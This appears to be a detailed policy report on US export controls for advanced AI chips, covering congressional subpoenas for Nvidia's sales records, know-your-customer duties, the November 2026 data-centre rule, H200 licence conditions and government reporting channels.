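Any company could cite one passage in *Mazars*, where the Court repeated that Congress may not use a subpoena for law enforcement, which belongs to the executive and the courts. Nvidia could argue that the committee was doing this. The lawmakers suspected that someone had broken export law to supply DeepSeek, and they asked for the names, dates and quantities that a criminal investigator would request.

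The attorney general's brother made a similar argument in *McGrain* and lost. Investigating how well a law works often means finding out who has broken it, and courts don't examine legislators' motives if the inquiry has a valid purpose. The breadth of the request also helps the committee, because it covered many companies that nobody suspected of anything and so looks more like a study of the market than preparation for a trial.

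A company could also object that this same range made the request too broad, since it covered eleven countries and began in 2020, more than two years before the United States restricted the chips. But the Supreme Court has allowed much broader demands. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), it upheld a subpoena for "all records, correspondence and memoranda" of an organisation on a specified subject. The Court reasoned that the permissible breadth depends on the inquiry, and that a committee can't be expected to know in advance which records an organisation keeps. The 500-chip request was more specific about the details sought, and its threshold excluded small buyers.

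The committee could have answered most of the breadth objection by limiting a subpoena to Singapore and Malaysia from August 2022 onward, but it would have lost the records of earlier sales, which help to identify new buyers. A negotiation might well have ended between the broad and narrow requests, since a committee can accept less than it asked for.

Nvidia would also gain little by arguing that foreign affiliates, such as its sales office in Singapore, hold the records. House rules authorise subpoenas to people and organisations "within the United States", which includes Nvidia, a Californian company. In ordinary lawsuits, American courts usually make a parent company produce records that it controls, even if a subsidiary keeps them abroad.

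Independent companies are harder to reach with a subpoena. If Nvidia's records name a Taiwanese server maker but not that company's customers, a subpoena would not oblige Nvidia to find out who they are. This objection could keep more names from the committee than any other, and no ruling on congressional power would overcome it.

### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

A customer list can be a trade secret, but Congress can still compel a company to hand it over. The Trade Secrets Act restricts what federal officials may disclose, not what a company may give to a committee. Federal courts have also held, in cases such as *Exxon v. FTC* (1978), that a law against public disclosure does not justify withholding documents from Congress, because giving them to a committee does not itself make them public.

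Nvidia could instead claim a common-law privilege, a right to confidentiality that judges developed, such as the one between lawyers and clients. The House has long let its committees decide whether to accept such claims. Under the rules of the House Select Committee on the CCP, the chair decides, and a witness can appeal to the full committee.

*Mazars* cast some doubt on that position. The Court remarked that recipients of subpoenas "have long been understood" to keep their common-law privileges, and some lawyers think this means Congress must respect them. The Congressional Research Service says the remark was not part of the ruling and may only describe what committees often choose to do. Even if the lawyers are right, it would not help Nvidia much, because courts give trade secrets only limited protection and often order companies to disclose them under restrictions on who may see them.

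A non-disclosure agreement is an even weaker ground for refusing, because two companies can't cancel a legal duty by signing a contract. Many such agreements make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. A letter from Congress may not trigger that exception, so a company that answers one voluntarily could face a claim from its customer. Even a cooperative company therefore has a reason to prefer what congressional staff call a "friendly subpoena", which provides legal cover for handing over the documents.

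### Getting the records from the Commerce Department

A committee can also ask the Commerce Department, rather than the company, for export records. Under section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act (*§ 4820. Enforcement* in the U.S. Code), the department must make any information obtained under the act or the Export Administration Regulations available to a committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" if the committee's chairman or senior minority member asks. This includes licence applications and reports. The committee may not pass on confidential information unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

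Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, can request export records without the Republican chairman's agreement, a power that the House's subpoena rules do not give him. Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022), a law firm article, explains that most agencies are likely to comply with a relevant committee's request for documents but may give an individual member's request lower priority.

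The act doesn't define "appropriate jurisdiction". House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking almost certainly qualify, because the president must notify both before changing the export regulations. The Select Committee has a good argument too, since the House resolution that created it treats it as a committee "for all purposes of law or rule". The Commerce Department might object that the Select Committee has no authority over legislation. Moolenaar could avoid the dispute by asking Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman and his ally in the Nvidia inquiry, to make the request.

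A larger problem is that the department can hand over only what it has. Most sales to Malaysia and Singapore between 2020 and 2025 needed no licence, so the department's licensing files could not have supplied the list the committee wanted from Nvidia. Those files should become more useful under the November 2026 rule.

Megaspeed is a partial exception, because the act covers evidence obtained in an investigation, which would include any records of sales to Megaspeed that Nvidia gave the department. A committee could encourage the department to subpoena companies for similar records about other buyers, then ask the department for the results.

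If the department refused, the committee would find it harder to force compliance than it would with Nvidia. The act requires that the records "shall be made available" but sets no penalty for withholding them. The committee could subpoena an official, but the Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute someone who withholds documents on the president's instructions. The Congressional Research Service warns in a separate report on contempt that a civil suit could take too long to be useful. The executive branch also claims a privilege over open law-enforcement files, which Congress disputes. That claim could delay the release of the department's Megaspeed records, but Nvidia could not use it to withhold its own.

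## What sellers must find out about their buyers

How much Nvidia or the Commerce Department can tell a committee about a buyer depends largely on what the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require sellers to ask. The EAR forbid certain sales without a licence and leave the seller to determine whether a sale needs one. They contain no general rule that a chip seller must identify every customer.

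Suppose a Malaysian cloud company founded two years ago orders 600 H100s in December 2026. A Taiwanese server maker buys the chips from Nvidia, installs them in 75 servers and ships the servers to Malaysia, where a distributor delivers them. The server maker is therefore the re-exporter and must do most of the checking.

### What counts as knowledge

Many prohibitions in the EAR apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of something, such as a military end use. The definition of knowledge covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. It also covers "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

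If a salesperson hears that the Malaysian company's main tenant is a military laboratory in China and tells colleagues not to ask about it, the server maker can't later claim it didn't know. An employee's knowledge can count as the company's, even if the chief executive never heard about it. A seller that relied on skilfully forged documents and had no reason to be suspicious is in a much better position.

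Under the know-your-customer guidance in the EAR, a seller has "no affirmative duty" to check what the customer tells it unless there are red flags or another part of the regulations expressly requires it. Once a red flag appears, the seller must ask questions. If the answers don't remove the suspicion, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. The guidance also advises against "self-blinding" by cutting off information that would normally reach the seller.

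Know-your-customer checks under the Export Administration Regulations are mainly a way for chip sellers to avoid liability. A seller that skips them has generally not broken the law if the sale needed no licence and there were no red flags, whereas a bank breaks the law by opening an account without identifying the customer, even if the customer turns out to be honest. The seller still takes a risk, because it will have little to show investigators if the chips turn up in China.

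Some licence requirements depend on the destination or on who owns the buyer, and they apply whatever the seller knows. BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed export without proving knowledge. If the Malaysian company secretly has a Chinese parent, the server maker needs a licence even if the company lied about its ownership, although BIS would probably be more lenient with a seller that had made serious checks.

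### Checking the Malaysian order

The server maker first classifies the goods. An H100 is well above the total processing performance (TPP) threshold for the most tightly controlled class of chips, and a server containing H100s falls into a matching class for computers. Nvidia can supply the classification, but the server maker remains responsible for using the right one.

The seller then compares the names of everyone involved, including the distributor and the freight forwarder, with government lists. The most important is BIS's Entity List of foreign companies and people that can receive controlled goods only under a licence. Other lists cover military end users, people who have lost their export privileges and targets of Treasury sanctions. Finding no match means little for a young company, because smugglers can found companies faster than BIS can list them. Even Megaspeed was not on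 the Entity List when Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to an Nvidia statement quoted in *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026).

Finding out who owns the buyer takes more work. A company register may show only that a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns the Malaysian firm, so the server maker has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent. The licence requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023.

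Some sellers came to doubt that they still needed a license to supply AI chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in May 2025 not to enforce the AI diffusion framework, which had rewritten the same part of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that the pause did not cover the requirement because it was older than the framework. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy AI chips* (2026) includes a comment that blames the confusion on BIS's own non-enforcement and gives a Malaysian subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent as an example.

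According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), BIS allowed data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence to continue using and servicing them until further notice. This concession does not cover the sales of those chips.

The server maker must also find out what the Malaysian company will do with the servers and who will rent them. It can easily check some of the answers. The 75 servers can draw about 750 kilowatts before cooling, so a genuine buyer should have a lease and an electricity supply suited to that load. The renters are harder to verify because a new cloud company may not have signed any customers yet.

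During these checks, the server maker must look for red flags. The general list in the EAR includes a buyer with little business background, a buyer that declines routine installation or maintenance, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. BIS added eight more in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Most of these concern chipmaking equipment, but one, a customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, could apply to a cloud company.

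In May 2025 BIS published separate guidance on the diversion of AI chips. Its red flags include a customer that first bought such chips after the October 2022 controls, a customer that won't give details of its headquarters or end users, and a data centre operator that can't confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips. BIS advised sellers to check when a new customer was founded and who owns it, and to obtain a signed statement of end use.

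The Malaysian company is two years old, which is a red flag. Its age alone is a poor reason to refuse the sale, because the AI boom has produced many honest new cloud companies. The server maker should ask for the company's lease, electricity contract, source of funds and the names of its expected tenants. If the company has ordered 600 chips for a room with power for 100, the server maker should hold the shipment.

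A seller may be tempted not to ask about a buyer, because an awkward answer can lose it the sale and give it the knowledge that makes the sale illegal. The ban on self-blinding is meant to remove that temptation, but it works only if an investigator can show that the seller had reason to be suspicious. This is harder to show for a distributor that never meets its customers, because it sees fewer warning signs.

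Even if every answer is satisfactory, the server maker now needs a licence, because Malaysia is one of the five countries that BIS added on 19 November 2026. The application must name the parties to the sale, so the US government learns who the buyer is before the chips ship. A month earlier, the order would have needed a licence only if the buyer had a parent in China or another restricted country. A sale to a buyer whose ultimate parent is American is still exempt if the seller reports it.

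The server maker must keep its records of the transaction for five years, so Congress may be unable to get older ones. In an April 2025 letter, the Select Committee asked Nvidia for sales going back to January 2020, but Nvidia was no longer required to have all the records from the first few months.

### Data centres with Chinese tenants

Before November 2026 the server maker had much less reason to ask about tenants. BIS stated in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would train AI models for Chinese customers for military or weapons use, but ordinary commercial renting remained lawful.

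The November rule leaves part of the old position in place and regulates the chips in the data centre. An exporter, re-exporter or company transferring chips within a country needs a licence if it has knowledge that they will go into a data centre that exceeds the 12,000,000 TPP limit for companies from Macau and D:5 countries. The rule calls anything above that limit "significant" computing power. How many chips it takes depends on the model:

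| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | TPP of 600 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,404 | 3.0 million |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 758 | 9.5 million |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 21.6 million |

If it had no other chips, the Malaysian company could rent all 600 of its H100s to Chinese tenants without reaching the limit, but 600 B200s would put it far over. The total includes chips already in the building and, as Morrison Foerster explain, chips in "linked data centers", sites networked to share work and data as a unified whole. A company therefore can't escape the limit by dividing one cluster between two buildings. But it may be able to keep Chinese tenants on a separate site, which Morrison Foerster suggest operators consider.

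The rule is less clear about whether to count tenants separately or together. In its introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit only if counted together. A cautious operator would add them up. It would also ask tenants whether they resell computing power, because the rule covers indirect access.

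An exporter needs the five-country licence whatever it knows, but the data-centre control applies only if it knows, or has the awareness that counts as knowing, that Chinese tenants will pass the limit. Even so, BIS requires exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence" rather than wait for red flags. Their checks must cover any ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau, which is wider than the test for a licence. A Chinese investor with 15% of the Malaysian company would not normally make it Chinese-headquartered, but the server maker still has to look for that investor.

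Duties continue after delivery. If the Malaysian company later buys more chips and lets its Chinese tenants pass the limit, it needs an American licence itself. This is true even if none of the servers has moved, because the EAR count a change of end use within a country as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who acquired the chips later and had no part in the original export.

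The EAR normally don't apply to a foreign product if its controlled American content falls below a set percentage of its value, often 25%. The exporter and the operator can't rely on this exemption for data centres covered by the new control.

One exception will be difficult to check. The new control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show their customers. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to recommend videos, but the provider would need a licence if the company used the same chips to train a language model. To tell whether the exception applies, the provider has to learn what the company is running as well as its name and owner, and the company can change what it runs in an afternoon.

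The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with some allowance for existing arrangements:

- Qualifying shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.
- Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.
- The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

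BIS may grant licences under the data-centre control, judging each application case by case. A data centre that carries on without one will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also warn that the rule contains contestable claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. An operator that thought renting was outside the EAR may therefore want legal advice on its past as well as its present contracts.

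The rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries applies even if no Chinese company is involved. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules. This gives governments a reason to help verify buyers, which a server maker in Taiwan can't easily do alone. It also gives the White House a way to pressure a country over the behaviour of private companies.

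The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS must still administer the rule and review the applications.

### Selling H200-class chips in China

A seller that wants to send chips to China itself must meet a longer list of conditions, which BIS set out in its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). An application that doesn't meet them still faces a presumption of denial.

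The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory chips, and it often limits how fast a large language model can produce text. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. So is AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an equivalent. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both. The chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule.

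The seller applying for the licence must certify or document each remaining condition, but depends on others for much of the information.

| Subject | What the applicant must certify or supply | Who is likely to have the information |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Exports to China and Macau of no more than 50% of US shipments | Chip designer |
| US supply | No delay to American orders and no diversion of foundry capacity | Chip designer and foundry |
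| End use | No military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological use | Chinese buyer |
| KYC | A description of how the ultimate consignee will keep out barred remote users | Chinese buyer |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud users from eight places, including China and Russia | Chinese buyer |
| Security | A description of the consignee's physical security | Chinese buyer |
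| Performance | Confirmation by an independent American laboratory | Laboratory |

The 50% cap is measured in TPP and applies to each product from the date it first shipped to American commercial customers. If customers in the United States have received 400,000 H200s for use there, exports to China can reach the equivalent of 200,000. A server maker applying for its own licence would have trouble proving that its exports fit under the cap without Nvidia's sales figures, so Nvidia has to take part even if another company makes the final sale.

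The KYC condition puts most of the work on the Chinese buyer. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's procedures and give it to BIS, along with the list of remote users. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not give barred parties access to the chips, or to any algorithm trained on them. The rule lets the exporter do this verification through the buyer.

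Another condition bars a buyer that offers cloud services from passing model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to any end user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS authorises it. Read literally, this would prevent such a company from publishing the weights of a model trained on its H200s, because anyone could then download them. Several leading Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights.

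A laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before export. The laboratory must be headquartered there, be free of Chinese control and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample from each batch. The test prevents a seller from shipping a more powerful chip under the H200's name, but it can't show who will use the chips after they arrive in China.

Under the January rule, only exports from the United States qualify. A server maker that ships H200s directly from Taiwan to China faces a presumption of denial, and so does a seller supplying a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A Chinese cloud company so has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China, where American officials have little access, than for one in Malaysia. This makes more sense if the rule is meant to sell China a limited number of chips on known terms than if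 it is meant to keep Chinese companies' chips where Americans can inspect them.

BIS expects about 100 more applications a year and estimates that each takes 29.7 minutes to submit. That may be right for the form, but it can hardly include investigating a Chinese company's tenants, so it gives little idea of what the checks will cost. BIS has promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it hasn't specified how often it will do this or how it will do it in China.

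### The factory that makes the chip

Export checks on finished chips would not stop a Chinese company from designing its own accelerator and ordering it from a foreign factory through an intermediary. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may know a design in detail without knowing who will use the chips. The same is true of the firms that package and test chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packagers to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. A foundry therefore can't rely on a customer's assurance that its chip is for a phone or a car, even if nothing looks suspicious.

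According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), there were originally three ways to overcome the presumption, which depended on whether BIS had approved the chip's designer, whether it had approved the packager, or whether the designer met the criteria for an "authorized" one. Transistor counts also matter, because a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors is less likely to be a powerful accelerator. The H100 has 80 billion, but Nvidia is an approved designer, so its foundry can make H100s without treating Nvidia as a possible front for someone else.

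The November rule narrowed these options for chip designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. BIS aimed the change at designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in countries for which advanced chips need a licence. A new chip designer in Singapore could find it harder to get its products made, even if it has no Chinese owners.

Outsiders have questioned whether BIS enforces the foundry rule. In mid-2026, Tom's Hardware quoted the analyst McGuire as saying that the May guidance on Chinese subsidiaries did not settle the question. He argued that if BIS was not enforcing the extra checks, those subsidiaries could also order chips from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company.

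### Who is responsible for each check

Several companies handle the Malaysian order, and the EAR put the main duty on whichever one makes the export, re-export or transfer. Companies can pay a lawyer or a screening service to do the checks, or require each other by contract to do them, but this doesn't remove their own liability.

| Company | Main responsibility in the Malaysian order |
|---|---|
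| Foundry | Check the chip's designer and overcome the presumption before shipping |
| Nvidia | Check the server maker, and act on what it knows about later buyers |
| Server maker | Check the Malaysian company, its owners and tenants, and obtain the licence |
| Distributor | Deliver only to the buyer named on the licence, and pass on anything suspicious |
| Malaysian cloud company | Answer truthfully, check its tenants, and get a licence if their use later requires one |

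When Nvidia sells to the Taiwanese server maker, it usually does not export the servers to Malaysia itself, so it has less responsibility than if it did. The EAR still forbid anyone to sell or transfer an item with knowledge that a violation is about to occur, or to help someone else commit one. Nvidia's liability for the later sale therefore depends much more on what it knew than the server maker's liability does.

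The distributor is the weak point, because it may be the only company that has met the buyer. If it conceals a Chinese owner from the server maker, the server maker may unknowingly apply for a licence using false information. The distributor has then probably violated the rules itself, but that may not deter a small foreign company with few assets and no other business in American technology.

A genuine cloud company has a commercial reason to answer a seller's questions. As Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) points out, a data centre's success depends on getting chips that are often subject to US controls. A company that expects to buy again next year will lose more by refusing than a front company that needs only one shipment.

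### Penalties

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully breaks the rules can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined up to $1 million for each violation. A company can be guilty too. Prosecutors must prove wilfulness, roughly that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, which is harder than proving that a seller ignored a red flag.

Civil penalties are easier to impose. BIS can demand up to $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the 600 H100s cost $30,000 each, the order is worth $18 million and the maximum civil penalty for shipping them without a licence is $36 million. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million civil penalty over unlicensed sales of hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei.

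BIS can also take away a company's export privileges. For a server maker whose business depends on Nvidia's chips, that could be worse than the fine. A seller can usually reduce a penalty by reporting its own violation and showing that it had a serious compliance programme, so careful records are useful even when the checks fail.

### Was Nvidia required to know its buyers?

The law requires companies to ask questions, verify the answers and stay out of suspicious transactions, according to *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* (Geraghty, 2026). Geraghty was rebutting supporters of Jensen Huang who argued in early December 2026 that Nvidia could not have known what its customers did with their chips.

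Geraghty is right that Nvidia could not sell restricted chips and ignore what happened next, but he goes too far if he means that it had to identify the final owner of every chip. Before November 2026, Nvidia had no general duty to verify a server maker's account of a sale to a Malaysian company unless it saw a red flag. The 2023 rule on ultimate parents required Nvidia to know more about its own exports.

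In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his prepared testimony of 3 December, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. Nvidia could be liable even if that is true, because the law also covers a company that was aware of a high probability that a customer was smuggling, or avoided finding out, without believing that it was. Huang also described a global team that does due diligence and identifies red flags, and what that team knew about Megaspeed matters more than what he personally believed.

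Nvidia also says that BIS never issued an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed. BIS uses these letters to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. The absence of a letter makes it more plausible that Nvidia missed the danger, but a seller must still act on red flags it could already see. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, has asked the department for a list of every such letter since January 2025, so Congress may soon know which customers the government warned sellers about.

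In Megaspeed's case, the most important period may be between the Commerce Department's request for sales records in May 2025 and Nvidia's block on sales. The request seems a clear reason to inquire further. Nvidia says it blocked sales in June, which would be a fairly prompt response, but its general counsel gave the date as October, which would not be. If Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed in between, or let server makers do so when it could have stopped them, it will need to show what it asked and why the answers satisfied it.

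## What must be reported to the government

Before November 2026, the Malaysian order for 600 H100s could have gone through without any American official learning the buyer's name, because the sale needed no licence and the servers never passed through an American port. The US government can learn buyers' names through several channels, each covering different sales.

| Channel | Who supplies the information | When | Main legal basis | End user named? |
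|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Exporter or re-exporter | Before shipment | ECRA | Yes |
| Customs export filing | Exporter in the United States, or its agent | Before the goods leave | Title 13 of the U.S. Code | Only if it is also the consignee |
| Report under a licence exemption | Usually the seller | Depends on the exemption | ECRA | Depends on the exemption |
| Demand for records | Anyone subject to the export rules | When BIS asks | ECRA | If the records name it |
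| Industry survey | Companies that BIS selects | By the survey's deadline | Defense Production Act | If BIS asks |

### Licence applications

A seller that needs a licence applies through the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) online system before it ships. The application lists the purchaser, any intermediate consignee, the ultimate consignee and the end user, along with the type of chip, quantity, value and intended use. BIS passes it to the departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can object. For the Malaysian order, the server maker would have to name both the distributor and the cloud company. The standard form has no field for the cloud company's tenants, but BIS requires a list of certain remote users for H200-class chips going to China.

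In late August 2026, applicants also had to state the total TPP of each AI item, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade-compliance website. These totals let BIS compare orders for different chips and see how much computing power it has approved for each country. The November rule may have ended this requirement, since it amended this part of the regulations and rescinded the AI diffusion framework, whose country quotas the instructions refer to.

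A licence records how many chips a seller is allowed to ship, but the seller may ship fewer because a buyer can cancel an order or take only part of it during the licence's term, which is usually four years. To find out how many chips the seller shipped, BIS has to check customs records or make reporting a condition of the licence.

### Customs filings

An exporter in the United States, or its agent, must file details of most shipments worth more than $2,500 in the government's Automated Export System. Licensed shipments need a filing whatever their value. The Census Bureau collects the data for trade statistics, and customs officers and BIS use it for enforcement. The deadline is 24 hours before loading for goods going by sea and normally two hours before departure for goods going by air.

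The filing lists the exporter, the ultimate consignee, the destination country, the goods, their quantity and value, and any licence number. It states whether the consignee is a direct consumer, a government body, a reseller or something else. An official can therefore see, for example, that 600 chips went to a reseller in Malaysia, but not who bought them from the reseller.

The exporter supplies all of this information, so a smuggler can falsify it. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said the smugglers falsified shipping paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

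The Malaysian order would not appear in the American system, because the server maker ships from Taiwan and makes its customs declaration there. The American export rules still apply to the chips, but BIS would have to ask Taiwan or the companies for the paperwork.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips from the country to get a permit and notify its government at least 30 days in advance. The rule applies at the step where a front company in Malaysia would send chips on to China. A smuggler is unlikely to give notice, but Malaysia can prosecute one who doesn't, even if American officials never learn of the shipment.

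### Reports in place of a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes lets a seller ship without a licence if it reports the sale. The most important example is in its November 2026 rule, which exempts American-owned companies in the five added countries from the licence requirement, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". According to Morrison Foerster, the American-owned company can be either the ultimate consignee or the end user, and the party making the export, re-export or transfer must report.

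If the Malaysian cloud company belonged to an American group, the Taiwanese server maker would report the sale to BIS instead of applying for a licence. The server maker must report even though the American parent knows far more about who owns the company and how it will use the chips. A server maker that wants to use the exemption should get proof of ownership before shipping. Because the exemption depends on the report, a seller that doesn't report has made an unlicensed export and risks the much heavier penalties for that.

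The reports could cover many chips, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all announced large data-centre investments in Malaysia. But the reports give BIS less control than licence applications. BIS can refuse a licence, whereas a company that falsely claims an American parent could receive its chips without BIS approving the sale. An American-owned data centre can also have Chinese tenants. The exemption does not remove the separate data-centre control, so a seller still has to check the tenants.

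The reports also won't settle the senators' questions about Nvidia's sales in Singapore, because the new requirement depends on where the chips go. An American company that has its Singapore office pay for servers in Texas doesn't have to report the purchase under this exemption, because the servers never enter any of the five countries.

BIS made the rule introducing the new duties public on 16 November, three days before it took effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department cited ECRA as its authority to act without first asking for comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice about another rule, identifies section 1762(a) as the provision that allows this. According to the same notice, the government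 can't penalise someone for failing to supply information unless the request has a valid control number from the White House Office of Management and Budget. This limit comes from the Paperwork Reduction Act and applies to any new reporting duty.

BIS has also required reports or advance notices under several other arrangements. The oldest dates from the October 2023 rule, which extended the controls, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Exporters of some powerful gaming chips to China could notify BIS 25 days in advance instead of applying for a full licence. BIS had those 25 days to decide whether to require one.

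Under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve a large data centre in advance, so that sellers can supply it without a separate licence for each order. Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade newsletter, reported that the data centre may have to admit American inspectors and limit the computing power it provides to certain customers. Sellers must obtain a certification from the data centre about how it will use the chips, and must report to BIS. Within the country, the data centre can pass the chips only to another approved site of its own. This suits a company that places many orders, because BIS can investigate it thoroughly once and then monitor it.

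Foundries must also report to the government, mainly on the companies that design the chips. The January 2025 foundry rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced quarterly reporting on designers that are "authorized" but not yet approved. Reporting began on 31 May 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. A designer can keep that status for only 180 days after applying for approval. BIS set this limit to apply after 13 April 2026, but later moved the deadline for applications to 31 December. The reports could reveal a Chinese company that orders its own accelerator through an intermediary, which a list of Nvidia's customers would not.

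### Records that BIS can demand

BIS can also demand information that companies don't routinely have to report. Section 1761 of ECRA allows the Commerce Department to require, inspect and obtain "books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the export rules. It can issue subpoenas for documents and testimony, and if someone refuses, a federal court can order them to comply. The department doesn't need a vote in Congress, so it could get the customer list from Nvidia more easily than the Select Committee could.

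The power is harder to use on a company with no presence in the United States. BIS can demand records from the Taiwanese server maker because the company re-exports controlled chips, but enforcing an American court order in Taiwan may be slow. BIS's best leverage is its ability to refuse the company's future licence applications or add it to the Entity List, because few server makers could survive without American chips.

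To demand records, BIS must also know which buyer to ask about. In May 2025 it already suspected Megaspeed, so it could ask Nvidia for records of every direct and indirect sale to that company. It would not make such a request about a front company that no one suspected. The main advantage of standing reports is that they can bring unfamiliar buyers to the government's attention.

Companies must keep export records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export itself, any re-export or diversion they know about, and any other end to the transaction. If Nvidia shipped chips in February 2020 and learned in 2023 that the buyer had sent them to China, it would have to keep the records until 2028.

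When the Select Committee wrote to Nvidia, the ordinary retention period covered only records from 16 April 2020 onward. In early December 2026 it covers only records from December 2021 onward, so almost two years of the requested records fall outside it. A company of Nvidia's size probably keeps its sales data longer for its own purposes, but a small distributor may not, and its records are the most likely to name the end user.

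Once BIS or another government agency asks for a record, the company can't destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five-year retention period ends. A congressional committee probably doesn't count as an "agency" under this rule, so records requested by Congress would depend on obstruction law for protection. The Treasury Department's sanctions office extended its own retention period from five years to ten in March 2025, after Congress doubled the time limit for bringing sanctions cases. A similar change for export records would help investigators trace old sales without requiring any new reports.

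### Surveys and the reporting of large clusters

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives the president a broader power to require companies to answer questions for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS conducts these surveys for the Commerce Department, and in January 2024 it began one on how American companies use older types of Chinese chips. A company that wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual can also go to prison for up to a year.

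Unlike the export rules, this power does not depend on goods leaving the country. BIS could ask Nvidia to name its large American buyers if it could connect the question to the defence industry. But a survey describes the market at one moment, and companies need months to answer. Congress also renews most of the act, including section 705, for limited periods. The renewal in force when the Select Committee wrote to Nvidia ran until 30 September 2025, so any later survey depends on a further extension.

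The Biden administration tried to use this power to require ongoing reporting. In October 2023 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from owners of large computing clusters, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring those reports. American companies would have had to report any cluster that could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for AI training (about 100,000 H100s) and that linked its machines at more than 300 gigabits a second. Developers would also have had to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

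Companies would have told BIS each quarter whether they had such a cluster or planned to acquire one within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. The owner of the cluster would have had to report whether it bought the chips directly from Nvidia or through other companies. But the proposal would have been little use for catching smugglers, because its threshold was about 200 times the Select Committee's threshold of 500 chips and it was meant to show the government where the most advanced AI development was taking place. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

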